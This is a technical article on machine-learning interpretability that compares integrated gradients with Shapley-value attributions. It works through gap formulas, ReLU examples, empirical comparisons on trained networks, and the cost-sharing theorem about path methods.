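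The monomial rule extends to analytic functions, which we can write near the baseline as a possibly infinite sum of monomials in the changes $x_i - x'_i$. Each method's attributions for the function are the sums of its attributions for the terms. The two methods agree for every input exactly when each term has equal exponents on all the features it contains. If any term has unequal exponents, the two sums are different power series, so they differ for some input. The series may converge only near the baseline, but the attributions are analytic in the input, so if they agree near the baseline they agree everywhere.

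The function $x_1^2x_2^2$ meets this condition at the baseline $(0,0)$, and both methods give each feature half of the output for every input. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, they disagree. Writing $u = x_1 - 1$ for the change in the first feature, we get

$$x_1^2x_2^2 = (1+u)^2 x_2^2 = x_2^2 + 2u\,x_2^2 + u^2x_2^2$$

The middle term has unequal exponents. For the input $(2,1)$, where $u$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the three terms contribute 1, 2 and 1:

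| Term | Value | IG for feature 1 | Shapley value of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2^2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $2u\,x_2^2$ | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| $u^2x_2^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | 4 | 7/6 | 3/2 |

The same thing happens to any term in which two or more features have equal exponents above 1. These terms don't appear in Sun and Sundararajan's theorem because moving the baseline produces terms with unequal exponents.

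### Agreement at one input

The methods can also agree at a particular input even if some terms have unequal exponents. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. At the input $(5,1)$, the output is 216. IG gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. The difference comes from the terms $3x_1^2x_2$ and $3x_1x_2^2$. But at $(1,1)$ these terms are equal and IG's unequal splits of them cancel, so both methods give 4 to each feature.

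Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, prove that integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on any product $h(t_1)\,h(t_2)\cdots h(t_k)$ that uses the same differentiable function $h$ for each feature. Here $t_i$ is the fraction of the way feature $i$ has moved from its baseline value to its input value. The two methods also agree on sums of such products, such as $t_1t_2 + e^{t_1}e^{t_2} + \cos t_1 \cos t_2$.

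In the proof, symmetry and completeness give each of the $k$ features a Shapley value of $\bigl(h(1)^k - h(0)^k\bigr)/k$. For IG, the partial derivative with respect to each feature along the diagonal is $h'(t)\,h(t)^{k-1}$, which integrates to the same value. The result also holds for continuous piecewise linear $h$.

Hama and colleagues point out that their interaction terms stay the same if we swap the features in them, and they call such functions "still quite special". This symmetry alone makes the two methods agree. If swapping the fractions $t_i$ of any two features in a smooth term leaves the term unchanged, both methods divide it equally among its features. But a term can be symmetric at one input and not at another, because the fractions depend on the input. At $(5,1)$, the cube above is $(5t_1 + t_2)^3$, which is no longer symmetric.

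### The same ranking with different values

An analyst who only wants to rank features by importance may not need IG and the Shapley value to give equal attributions. In a logistic regression without interaction terms, each feature adds an amount to the log-odds, and the logistic function converts the total into a probability. Hama and colleagues (2022) show that both methods rank the features by these amounts. The same is true of any differentiable, strictly increasing function of a linear model.

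Suppose the baseline log-odds of repayment are −3, and the applicant's income adds 4 and low debts add 2. The probability of repayment rises from 0.047 to 0.953. IG divides the increase in proportion to the log-odds contributions, with 0.603 for income and 0.302 for debts. The Shapley values are 0.684 and 0.222. Both methods attribute more of the increase to income than to debts, but income's share is larger under the Shapley value.

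No such theorem applies to networks, so Hama and colleagues tested the rankings on data. Their versions of the insertion and deletion tests switch features from one data point's values to another's and compare the curve of outputs with a straight line joining its ends. The insertion score is the area above the line, and the deletion score, which here comes from switching the features with the lowest attribution first, is the area below it. A higher score is therefore better in both tests, and a random order scores close to zero.

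| Data | Test | KernelSHAP | IG | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices in Bangalore | Insertion | 0.628 | 0.572 | −0.020 |
| House prices in Bangalore | Deletion | 0.423 | 0.422 | −0.023 |
| Electron collisions at CERN | Insertion | 18.535 | 18.289 | −0.380 |
| Electron collisions at CERN | Deletion | 16.752 | 16.315 | −0.268 |

The collision data have only 16 features, so the researchers could compute the Shapley values exactly from 65,536 model outputs. For the house data, they used 120,000 samples.

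The similar scores do not show that the attributions were similar, since two different rankings can score equally well. Li and colleagues' four-player games also showed that the ranking by Shapley value doesn't always score highest. A single interaction between features can be enough to stop it from doing so. Suppose three features add 3, 2 and 1 to the output, but the first two together add 1.5 less than their sum. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Switching the features in that order gives outputs of 3, 3.5 and 4.5, while switching the third before the second gives 3, 4 and 4.5, which scores better.

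### Nearly multilinear games

The 2023 paper by Hama and colleagues also applies IG to a game that is only approximately multilinear. In cohort Shapley, the worth of a set of features is the average prediction for data points that are similar to the target on those features. The method uses only real data points and doesn't require access to the model, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

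Their faster version, IGCS, gradually reduces the weight of dissimilar data points. Each feature $j$ has a variable $z_j$ that goes from 0 to 1, and a data point's weight is the product of $1 - z_j$ over the features on which it differs from the target. The worth is then a weighted average of predictions, and IG applies to it even if the features are yes/no. The weighted sum of predictions and the sum of the weights are both multilinear, but their ratio, which is the worth, generally is not.

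Hama and colleagues prove that with many features, the ratio is close to a multilinear function over almost the whole cube of values of $z$. They conclude that IGCS should be close to cohort Shapley. The theorem is weaker support for this than it seems, because nearly all of the change to be attributed happens in the small region near $z = 0$ that it doesn't cover. In the region it does cover, the dissimilar points have almost no weight left, so the average is already close to the target's own prediction.

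They also calculate that a mismatch first appears in terms that multiply the weights of two data points. If one point differs from the target on features 1 and 2, and another on features 2 and 3, the product is $(1-z_1)(1-z_2)^2(1-z_3)$. By the monomial rule, IG assigns half of this term to feature 2, while the Shapley value assigns it a third.

The numerical evidence is better. On the collision data, exact cohort Shapley scored 10.2 for insertion and 9.2 for deletion, and IGCS scored 9.7 and 8.8. These tests follow the average prediction for similar data points instead of switching features in the model. On 2,000 molecules with 1,024 yes/no features each, exact cohort Shapley was infeasible to compute. IGCS scored 0.318 for insertion in about half a second per molecule, while cohort Shapley estimated from half a million samples scored 0.149 and took 75 seconds. The sampled scores were still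 rising with the number of samples, so this comparison shows that IGCS gives a better ranking in less time, but not how close it comes to the exact values.

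## How far the two differ when they disagree

Sun and Sundararajan's theorem identifies the functions on which IG and the baseline Shapley value always agree, but doesn't measure the gap between them on other functions. With two features, the geometry behind the proof also gives the size of the gap.

### The gap for two features

Let $g = \partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$ again be the mixed derivative, which measures how strongly the two features interact at a point. Let $G_{\text{above}}$ and $G_{\text{below}}$ be its integrals over the triangles above and below the diagonal.

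Suppose the route up the left edge gives feature 2 a credit of $c$. As in the proof, moving the route rightwards adds the integral of $g$ over the area it sweeps (this is Green's theorem, the two-dimensional case of Stokes' theorem). The credit is therefore $c + G_{\text{above}}$ on the diagonal and $c + G_{\text{above}} + G_{\text{below}}$ on the right edge. The two edge routes average $c + (G_{\text{above}} + G_{\text{below}})/2$, so

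$$\mathrm{IG}_2 - \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G_{\text{above}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,G_{\text{below}}$$

Both methods are complete, so feature 1 has the same gap with the opposite sign.

For $x_1^2x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the mixed derivative is $2x_1$. At each $x_1$, the upper triangle has height $1 - x_1$ and the lower one has height $x_1$:

$$G_{\text{above}} = \int_0^1 2x_1(1-x_1)\,dx_1 = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad G_{\text{below}} = \int_0^1 2x_1 \cdot x_1\,dx_1 = \frac{2}{3}$$

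Half the difference is −1/6, which matches the shares of 1/3 and 1/2 that IG and the Shapley value give feature 2.

The two integrals add up to the joint effect, the part of the change in output that appears only when both features change. If $g$ never changes sign, the gap is therefore at most half the joint effect. The function $x_1^{100}x_2$ comes close to this limit. Its mixed derivative, $100x_1^{99}$, is tiny except near the right edge of the box, so 100/101 of the joint effect lies below the diagonal. IG gives feature 1 100/101, while the Shapley value gives it 1/2.

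If $g$ changes sign, the gap has no such limit. The function $30x_1x_2(x_1 - x_2)$ is zero at all four corners of the box from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so both Shapley values are zero. IG gives 10 to feature 1 and −10 to feature 2. Replacing 30 with a larger number can make the gap as large as we like, while the output at $(1,1)$ stays zero.

### Small changes

When the input is close to the baseline, we can approximate $g$ by a linear function. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the changes in the two features, and let $a$ and $b$ be the derivatives of $g$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the baseline. The constant part of $g$ contributes equally to both triangles and cancels. For the rest, we need the average position in each triangle. On average, feature 1 has covered a third of its change in the upper triangle and two thirds in the lower one, and for feature 2 it is the other way round. Each triangle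 has area $h_1h_2/2$, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 - \phi_2 \approx \frac{h_1h_2\,(b\,h_2 - a\,h_1)}{12}$$

The gap thus comes from interactions whose strength changes between the baseline and the input. A constant interaction, as in $x_1x_2$, produces no gap, however strong it is. If the interaction grows stronger mainly as feature 1 moves, IG gives feature 1 more credit than the Shapley value does. In $x_1^2x_2$, for example, $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and the formula gives −1/6, which is exact because $g$ is linear.

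With more than two features, the leading-order gap for each feature is the sum of such terms over every pair it forms with another feature. A three-way interaction like $x_1x_2x_3$ adds nothing at this order because it is multilinear.

Halving both changes reduces the gap to about an eighth, but reduces the total change in output only to about a half if the slopes at the baseline aren't zero. A nearby baseline therefore usually makes the choice between the methods less important. Feng and colleagues give formulas for $x_1x_2^2$ with any baseline, which show how much this can matter:

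| Baseline | Input | Change in output | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| $(0, 10)$ | $(1, 11)$ | 121 | 110.33 and 10.67 | 110.50 and 10.50 |

The gap is 1/6 in both rows because it depends only on the changes in the features. This is a sixth of the change in output in the first row and about 0.14% of it in the second.

The gap in the first row is also small compared with the error of a cruder method. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes attributions for $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, where the output is 2, using a zero baseline. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 2 to each feature, for a total of 4, twice the correct total. IG gives 4/3 and 2/3, and the Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2.

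### The cube of a sum

For $(x_1+x_2)^3$, the mixed derivative is $6(x_1+x_2)$, so $a$ and $b$ are both 6 and the approximation is again exact. With a baseline of zero and an input of $(5,1)$, the gap for feature 2 is

$$\frac{5 \cdot 1 \cdot (6 \cdot 1 - 6 \cdot 5)}{12} = -10$$

This matches the earlier attributions to $x_2$, 36 under IG and 46 under the Shapley value. IG's attributions, 180 and 36, have the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features, as proportionality requires. Sundararajan and Najmi find this "a bit more principled".

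The gap of 10 is 4.6% of the output of 216, and for this function it never exceeds 4.9% of the output if both features are positive. But the Shapley value of $x_2$ is 28% higher than its IG attribution. The choice of method therefore matters to someone interested in $x_2$, but not to someone who only wants to know the main reason for the output.

### A single ReLU unit

In a ReLU network, interactions are concentrated at the kinks. Consider one unit,

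$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

and let both features go from 0 to 1. On the diagonal, the sum inside the brackets is $3\alpha - 2$, so the unit is active only on the last third of the line. There the slopes are 2 and 1, and IG gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, in proportion to the weights. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each, because neither feature can activate the unit alone. Raising only $x_1$ brings the sum to 0, and raising only $x_2$ brings it to −1.

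The gap formula also works here if we treat the interaction as lying entirely on the kink, the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 2$. Crossing the kink from left to right raises the slope in $x_2$ from 0 to 1, so the integral over each triangle equals the length of the $x_2$ range that the kink covers there. The kink meets the diagonal at $(2/3, 2/3)$, so the integral is 1/3 above the diagonal and 2/3 below it. The gap for feature 2 is therefore −1/6, as it was for $x_1^2x_2$.

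If we replace the 2 that the unit subtracts with other thresholds, IG's split stays the same, but the Shapley value's does not:

| Threshold | Output at $(1,1)$ | Share of $x_1$ under IG | Share of $x_1$ under the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 50% |

At a threshold of 0, the unit is active throughout the box, so it is linear there. At 1, only $x_1$ can activate the unit alone, which raises its Shapley value. From 2 upwards, the unit needs both features to activate, and their weights no longer affect the Shapley split. At 1.5, the methods agree only because the diagonal happens to cut the kink into two parts that cover equal ranges of $x_2$.

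In a network with one hidden layer, the output is a weighted sum of such units. Both methods are linear, so the gap for the network is the same weighted sum of the gaps for its units. Units that are active throughout the box, or inactive throughout it, contribute nothing to the gap. The remaining gaps may cancel or add up, so we can't infer the size of the total gap from the number of units that switch inside the box.

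### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

The two methods can also respond very differently when the input moves slightly. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function $|x_1 - x_2|$, which a network can build from a max or two ReLUs, with a baseline of $(0,0)$. The line from the baseline to any input with $x_2 > x_1$ lies on one side of the kink, where the slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are −1 and 1. Both signs reverse if $x_1 > x_2$, because the line then lies on the other side.

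| Input | Output | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1.01)$ | 0.01 | −1 and 1.01 | 0 and 0.01 |
| $(1, 0.99)$ | 0.01 | 1 and −0.99 | 0.01 and 0 |

Moving $x_2$ by 0.02 changes the IG attribution of $x_1$ by 2. The jump stays close to this size however near the two inputs are to the kink, so no fixed multiple of the distance between them can bound it. (The paper prints the signs for $x_1$ the wrong way round, but the size of the jump is correct.)

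Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the gradient is Lipschitz. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, that the slope with respect to feature $i$ is never larger than $M$ in absolute value, and that feature $i$ ranges over an interval of length $d_i$. Then moving the input by a distance $\delta$, with the baseline fixed, changes the feature's IG attribution by at most

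$$\left(M + \frac{d_i\,\beta}{2}\right)\delta$$

The attribution is the feature's change from baseline times its average slope along the line, and the bound has one part for each factor. The change from baseline shifts by at most $\delta$, which contributes at most $M\delta$. The point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line also moves by $\alpha\delta$, or $\delta/2$ on average, so the average slope shifts by at most $\beta\delta/2$. Multiplying this by the feature's change, which is at most $d_i$, gives the second part.

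The guarantee is weak for functions that are smooth but nearly kinked. Rounding off the kink with $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + 0.0001}$ makes the gradient Lipschitz with $\beta = 200$, but the IG attribution of $x_1$ still moves from −0.41 to 0.41 between the two inputs in the table. If $x_1$ ranges from 0 to 1, the theorem's bound on this change is 2.02, which is too large to rule out even a jump the size of the original one.

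A jump requires the line to run along a kink for part of its length. The line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ crosses the kink of $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at a single point, which shifts gradually as the input moves, so this kink causes no jump. For a unit in the first layer, the line can run along the kink only if the baseline lies on it, as a baseline of zero does whenever the unit has no constant term.

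The baseline Shapley value is Lipschitz in the input whenever the model is, and every ReLU network is Lipschitz. If the output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, moving the input by $\delta$ moves each corner of the box by at most $\delta$ and changes the output there by at most $K\delta$. Each marginal contribution is a difference between two corner outputs, so it changes by at most $2K\delta$. The Shapley value is an average of these contributions, so it also changes by at most $2K\delta$.

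### Two small trained networks

Few studies compare the numbers the two methods give for the same trained network. Feng and colleagues did so in two simulations with known functions. For each, they generated 10,000 noisy data points, with every feature between −1 and 2, and trained ReLU networks on them. They could calculate the Shapley values without sampling because five features need only 32 model outputs and eight need 256.

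The first function was additively separable, with five features, so the two methods agree exactly on the function itself. Any gap on the network must come from how it approximates the function. At 100 random inputs, with every baseline value at 0.5, Feng and colleagues judged that the gaps were not substantial. The second function had eight features and several kinds of interaction, including $0.5x_3x_4^2$, $2\max(x_5, x_6)$ and $1.5|x_7 + x_8|$. The gaps on the network were not much larger than those on the function itself.

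Feng and colleagues present the gaps as histograms and give no correlation or average error, so we cannot compare their results directly with other studies. Their baseline, the middle of the range, also favours agreement because no feature can move more than 1.5 from it. The term $0.5x_3x_4^2$ can then produce a gap of at most 0.28, compared with 2.25 from a baseline of −1, where a feature can move by 3.

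### Networks that predict physical fields

*OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements, although its main aim was to train a network that predicts Shapley values quickly. The models it explains are neural operators, which take a physical field, such as the temperature at every point on a grid, and predict another field, often the same quantity at a later time. Each grid point is a feature, and the output being explained is the predicted value at one location.

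Stiller and colleagues computed IG with 50 points on the line and estimated Shapley values from 300,000 model runs, using a zero baseline for both. The table gives medians over 30 test inputs with three output locations each. The first number is the correlation between the two sets of attributions. The second is the relative error, which is 0 if IG matches the Shapley estimates exactly and 1 if IG assigns zero to every feature.

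| Model | 64 features | 256 features | 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat along a line | 1.000; 0.017 | 0.997; 0.099 | 0.945; 0.373 |
| Heat on a surface | 1.000; 0.010 | 0.994; 0.117 | 0.933; 0.394 |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow | 0.999; 0.043 | 0.997; 0.094 | 0.958; 0.317 |
| Waves in shallow water | 0.729; 0.731 | 0.915; 0.455 | 0.898; 0.529 |

The heat models help show how much of the error is noise. The heat equation is linear, and a network that has learned it well is nearly linear too, so the two methods should give almost the same results. They do with 64 features, but with 1,024 features the relative error is nearly 0.4. Most of that error probably comes from the Shapley estimates, since 300,000 runs are few for so many features. The similar error for Burgers' equation is therefore not evidence that the two methods really differ.

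Noise cannot explain the disagreement for shallow water with 64 features, because the network that Stiller and colleagues trained to predict Shapley values matched the same estimates with a relative error of 0.093 and a correlation of 0.996. IG's error was about eight times as large. Agreement was intermediate for flow past a cylinder, with 64 regions as features and an average flow as the baseline, where the correlation was 0.916 and the error 0.415.

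The shallow-water result may still exaggerate the gap in normal use. The 64 features form an 8-by-8 grid, but the model was trained only on grids with at least 16 points per side. Stiller and colleagues also warn that a zero baseline can be physically implausible for some of their models. With 256 features, which is within the training range, the correlation rises to 0.915. That fits the theory that Shapley values approach IG as the players become smaller and more numerous. But changing the grid also affects how well the model works, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

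Numerical error in IG can also look like a difference between the methods. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed IG exactly for three image classifiers with a black baseline, using the fact that a ReLU network's gradient is piecewise constant along a line, so the integral is a finite sum. The usual approximation was off by 25% to 45% on average. In the shallow-water model, using too few integration points probably doesn't explain the gap. With 256 features, Stiller and colleagues measured how well each method's attributions predict the model's output when only some of the grid points are switched on, and IG did worse than their trained network however many integration points they used.

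Software can also cause errors. Stiller and colleagues report that versions of PyTorch before 2.11 could return wrong gradients for these models on Apple's graphics chips, and that this affected the IG results in an earlier version of their paper.

They attribute the close agreement on most of their models to the games being close to additive. That limits how far the results extend, because a network whose features interact strongly could behave more like the shallow-water model than the heat models. Neither study tested image classifiers or language models.

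## Whether the axioms leave only path methods

IG and the baseline Shapley value are both mixtures of path methods. IG follows the diagonal of the box, and the Shapley value averages over paths along its edges. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues stated that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance together. They took this from a theorem about cost sharing, but for neural networks the claim is false unless we add an axiom about the sign of attributions.

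### Friedman's theorem

The economist Eric Friedman presented the theorem in a 1997 working paper, *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing*, and published a direct proof in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004). It covers cost functions that are zero at zero demand, never fall as a demand rises, and have continuous slopes. A cost-sharing method takes such a function and a list of demands, and returns a share for each good. No share may be negative. The theorem states that these two descriptions pick out the same methods:

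- The method is complete and additive, and it satisfies dummy.
- The method is a mixture of monotone path methods.

The weights in the mixture can depend on the demands but not on the cost function. The mixture can include infinitely many paths, in which case an integral replaces the weighted average.

Dividing the total cost in proportion to demand, regardless of how much cost each demand causes, is complete and additive but violates the dummy axiom. In *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*, Moulin and Vohra (2003) give postage as a real example of ignoring cost differences, since rural and urban letters need the same stamp.

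A similar result holds for games with a continuum of players. Suppose a firm uses labour from workers and money from savers. Under Aumann and Shapley's symmetry axiom, any two players can swap names, even a worker and a saver. Haimanko's *Partially Symmetric Values* (1998) allows swaps only between players of the same type. If the types are large enough, the possible values are path methods and their mixtures. The workers no longer have to arrive at the same pace as the savers, so the path can leave the diagonal.

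### How shares become weights on paths

Suppose two cost functions $F$ and $G$ have the same slope in good 1 at every point. Then $F - G$ doesn't depend on good 1. It may fall as other demands rise, but we can write it as $H - K$, where $H$ and $K$ are cost functions that don't depend on good 1. This gives $F + K = G + H$. By the dummy axiom, good 1's share is zero under both $H$ and $K$, so by additivity its share is the same under $F$ and $G$. A good's share therefore depends only on the cost function's slope in that good.

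Now suppose $F$ is at least as steep in good 1 as $G$ at every point. Then $F - G$, plus a steep enough function of the other demands, is itself a cost function. Good 1 cannot pay a negative share of it, so good 1 pays at least as much under $F$ as under $G$. An additive rule with this property must be a weighted sum of the slopes at different points of the box, with no negative weights. (This is the Riesz representation theorem, and the sum is generally an integral.)

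Completeness links the weights of different goods. In the simplest case, there are two goods and the demand for each is one indivisible unit. Good 1 adds $C(1,0)$ to the cost if it comes first and $C(1,1) - C(0,1)$ if it comes second. Its share $s_1$ is a weighted sum of these two increases, and good 2's share $s_2$ has the same form:

$$s_1 = a\,C(1,0) + b\,\bigl[C(1,1) - C(0,1)\bigr]$$

$$s_2 = c\,C(0,1) + d\,\bigl[C(1,1) - C(1,0)\bigr]$$

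The two shares must add up to $C(1,1)$ for every cost function. The terms in $C(1,0)$ cancel only if $a = d$, and those in $C(0,1)$ only if $b = c$. The terms in $C(1,1)$ add up to $C(1,1)$ only if $b + d = 1$. Together these conditions give $a + b = 1$, so $a$ is the weight of the route that raises good 1 first and $b$ is the weight of the other route.

Moulin and Vohra prove the general result for whole-number demands, and credit Yuntong Wang with an earlier proof in 1999. They represent the weights as one unit of flow through the grid, from zero to the actual demands, with equal flow into and out of each intermediate point. Such a flow can always be split into monotone paths, and the amount that follows each path is that path's weight. The flow is unique, but there may be more than one way to split it, because two paths that cross can exchange the parts beyond the crossing without changing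 the flow along any edge.

### Three sets of weights

Friedman's examples of methods generated by paths are Aumann–Shapley, Shapley–Shubik and serial cost sharing. *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992) introduced the last of these. With $n$ customers for a single good, the one with the smallest demand, $q_1$, pays $1/n$ of the cost of producing $nq_1$ units. The next pays the same amount, plus $1/(n-1)$ of the extra cost of raising everyone except the first customer to the second-smallest demand, and so on. Along the corresponding path, all demands rise at the same rate, and each stops when it reaches its final level.

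Suppose the cost is the cube of the total demand, and two customers demand 1 and 3 units. The total cost is 64:

| Method | Where the weight goes | Customer 1 pays | Customer 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann–Shapley (IG) | All on the diagonal | 16 | 48 |
| Shapley–Shubik | Half on each route along the edges | 19 | 45 |
| Serial cost sharing | All on the path through $(1,1)$ | 4 | 60 |

Under serial cost sharing, customer 1 pays 4, half the cost of two units, however much customer 2 demands. This protects small customers when costs rise steeply, but it makes little sense for features in different units. If age rises by 35 years and income by 30,000, age completes its change by the time income has risen by 35.

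### From costs to networks

Sundararajan and colleagues cited Friedman instead of giving their own proof for networks, and argued that cost sharing is the same problem as attribution with the baseline at zero. In 2011, Sun and Sundararajan had written only that they "suspect" a similar result for attribution.

Lundstrom and colleagues compared the two settings in 2022 and found several differences:

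| | Friedman's theorem | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Zero | Any input |
| Output at the baseline | Zero | Any number |
| Effect of raising a feature | Never lowers the output | Can raise or lower it |
| Slopes | Continuous | Can jump at kinks |
| Shares | Never negative | Can be negative |

Shifting the features and the output removes the first two differences. The sign of the shares is harder to deal with. In cost sharing, shares are defined as non-negative, so non-negativity doesn't appear in the list of axioms. Networks need negative attributions, because the attributions must add up to a negative number whenever the output falls. But if we drop the restriction, the weights on paths can be negative too.

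### A path that goes round a loop

Let $f = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. Consider a path that goes once round the square and then to the input by way of $(1,0)$. On each leg only one feature moves, and it gets the whole change in output:

| Leg | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0) \to (1,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0) \to (1,1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,1) \to (0,1)$ | −1 | 0 |
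| $(0,1) \to (0,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,0) \to (1,0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0) \to (1,1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Total | −1 | 2 |

We can turn this into a method for every baseline and input by stretching the loop to fit the box between them. If there are more than two features, the path can change the others at the end. Like any method that uses the same path for every model, this one is complete, linear and implementation-invariant, and it satisfies the dummy axiom.

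Yet it is not a mixture of monotone path methods. Every monotone path gives $x_1$ an attribution between 0 and 1 here, so no weighted average of such paths can give −1. In the flow on the grid, the loop puts a weight of 2 on the route that raises $x_1$ first and −1 on the other route. The weights still add up to 1, so completeness holds despite the negative weight.

Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a path from $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. For the function $x_1x_2$, the attributions along this path are 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, even though the output is 0 at both ends and $x_2$ has the same value at both.

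Nobody recommends these loops for explaining a prediction, but a counterexample doesn't have to be useful to refute Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that the axioms rule out everything except path methods. They described paths as monotone and drew only monotone ones, although their formal definition omits this condition. If we count loops as path methods, the example no longer contradicts the claim, but Friedman's theorem, which is about monotone paths, no longer supports it either.

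Paths that double back also arise in practice. Conductance, which credits a network's hidden units, moves the input along the straight line and follows the units' values. Lundstrom and colleagues note that these values need not rise steadily. Suppose one unit has the value $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$, another has the value $\alpha$, and the output is their product. The first unit is at 0 at both ends of the line, but conductance gives it −2/3 and the second unit 2/3. A rule that allowed only monotone paths would exclude conductance.

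### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as features move from baseline to input. The loop violates this axiom because it gives $x_1$ an attribution of −1 for $x_1x_2$, which never falls on the way from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The axiom still allows negative attributions for functions that fall somewhere.

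For models with continuous slopes, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a mixture of monotone path methods. It is easy to check that the mixtures satisfy the axioms. The other direction takes four steps:

1. Show that the model's behaviour outside the box doesn't matter. If two models agree inside the box, their difference is zero there, so neither the difference nor its negative ever falls. Neither can have a negative attribution, so the attributions of the difference are all zero.
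2. Shift and reverse the features, as Sundararajan and Najmi did, so that the baseline is zero and every feature rises.
3. Add a steep linear function, again as they did, so that the model never falls. By positivity, the method gives no negative shares of the new function, so Friedman's theorem represents it as a mixture of monotone paths.
4. Subtract the linear function. Completeness, linearity and dummy already fix its attributions, and every path method gives the same ones. The same mixture therefore gives the attributions for the original model.

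For example, take $f = -x_1x_2$, again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Adding $x_1 + x_2$ gives $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, which never decreases in the box. IG attributes 1/2 of this function to each feature. Subtracting each feature's attribution of 1 for the linear part leaves −1/2, which is the correct IG attribution for $-x_1x_2$. The loop method gives $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ the attributions 2 and −1. These are not cost shares because one is negative, so Friedman's theorem doesn't apply and the proof fails at step 3.

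Few trained networks are non-decreasing in every feature, but linearity makes the axiom relevant to any smooth model, because every such model is the difference between two non-decreasing functions. The axiom also constrains the attributions of single features. If the output never falls as feature $i$ moves towards its input value, we can add a steep linear function of the other features to make the whole model non-decreasing. The dummy axiom ensures that this addition doesn't change feature $i$'s attribution, which therefore cannot be negative.

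Sun and Sundararajan used this single-feature version in 2011, under the name conditional nonnegativity. They proved that, on multilinear functions, the only methods that satisfy it along with additivity and a slightly stronger form of dummy are weighted averages over orders of the features. In the purchasing example, every method that satisfies these axioms must therefore attribute between 44 and 82.5 to the foreign price, the range across the six orders. The 2017 claim about networks did not include such an axiom.

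*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) still repeats the older version of the claim, citing Friedman as proof that only path methods satisfy completeness, additivity and dummy. The method it proposes follows the model's largest gradients. Its path therefore depends on the model, which puts it, like Guided IG, outside the class that the theorem describes.

### Networks with kinks

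The repaired theorem assumes continuous slopes, which ReLU networks lack. Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to networks that combine ReLU or max-pooling layers with analytic ones, meaning layers that equal a power series near every point. They show that the points where such a network is not analytic have zero volume in the box. If a method satisfies the four axioms, its attributions for smooth models determine its weights on paths. If the method is also defined for the network, it must use the same weights there, provided that almost every path in the mixture spends no time on kinks. A path may still cross a kink, since crossing takes only an instant.

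The proof approximates the network's slope in one feature by smooth functions, from below and from above. By positivity, the feature's attribution lies between those of the two approximations. These bounds meet at the value that the mixture gives if the paths only cross kinks, but they may not meet if a path runs along a kink. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the diagonal from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the slope in $x_1$ is 0 on one side of the path and 1 on the other. The best bounds on the attribution of $x_1$ are therefore 0 and 1, which barely constrain it.

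One way to settle such ties is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as its bend gets sharper. Softplus has slope 1/2 at zero however sharp the bend, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get 1/2 of the maximum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG on networks with ReLUs and maxima agrees with IG on their softplus approximations. The repaired theorem applies to a softplus network without any condition on the paths, because the network has no kinks.

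The extension also has a gap that matters for the Shapley value. Lundstrom and colleagues count both the kinks and the surface of the box as exceptional points. When two or more features change, the routes along the edges lie entirely on that surface, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them. The gap seems easy to close, since the same approximation works at surface points where the network has no kink.

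### Two related claims

Xu and co-authors made a similar claim in their 2020 paper on Blur IG, adding affine scale invariance to the axioms and again citing Friedman. Lundstrom and colleagues refute it with a path that goes once around the box and then follows the diagonal. For $x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the loop contributes −1 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, and the diagonal contributes 1/3 and 2/3, for totals of −2/3 and 5/3. The loop stretches with the box, so changing the features' units or zero points doesn't affect the attributions, and the method satisfies the added axiom too.

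Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction to two cost-sharing problems has the same flaw. It requires non-negative attributions for both non-decreasing functions, but linearity and affine scale invariance do not guarantee them.

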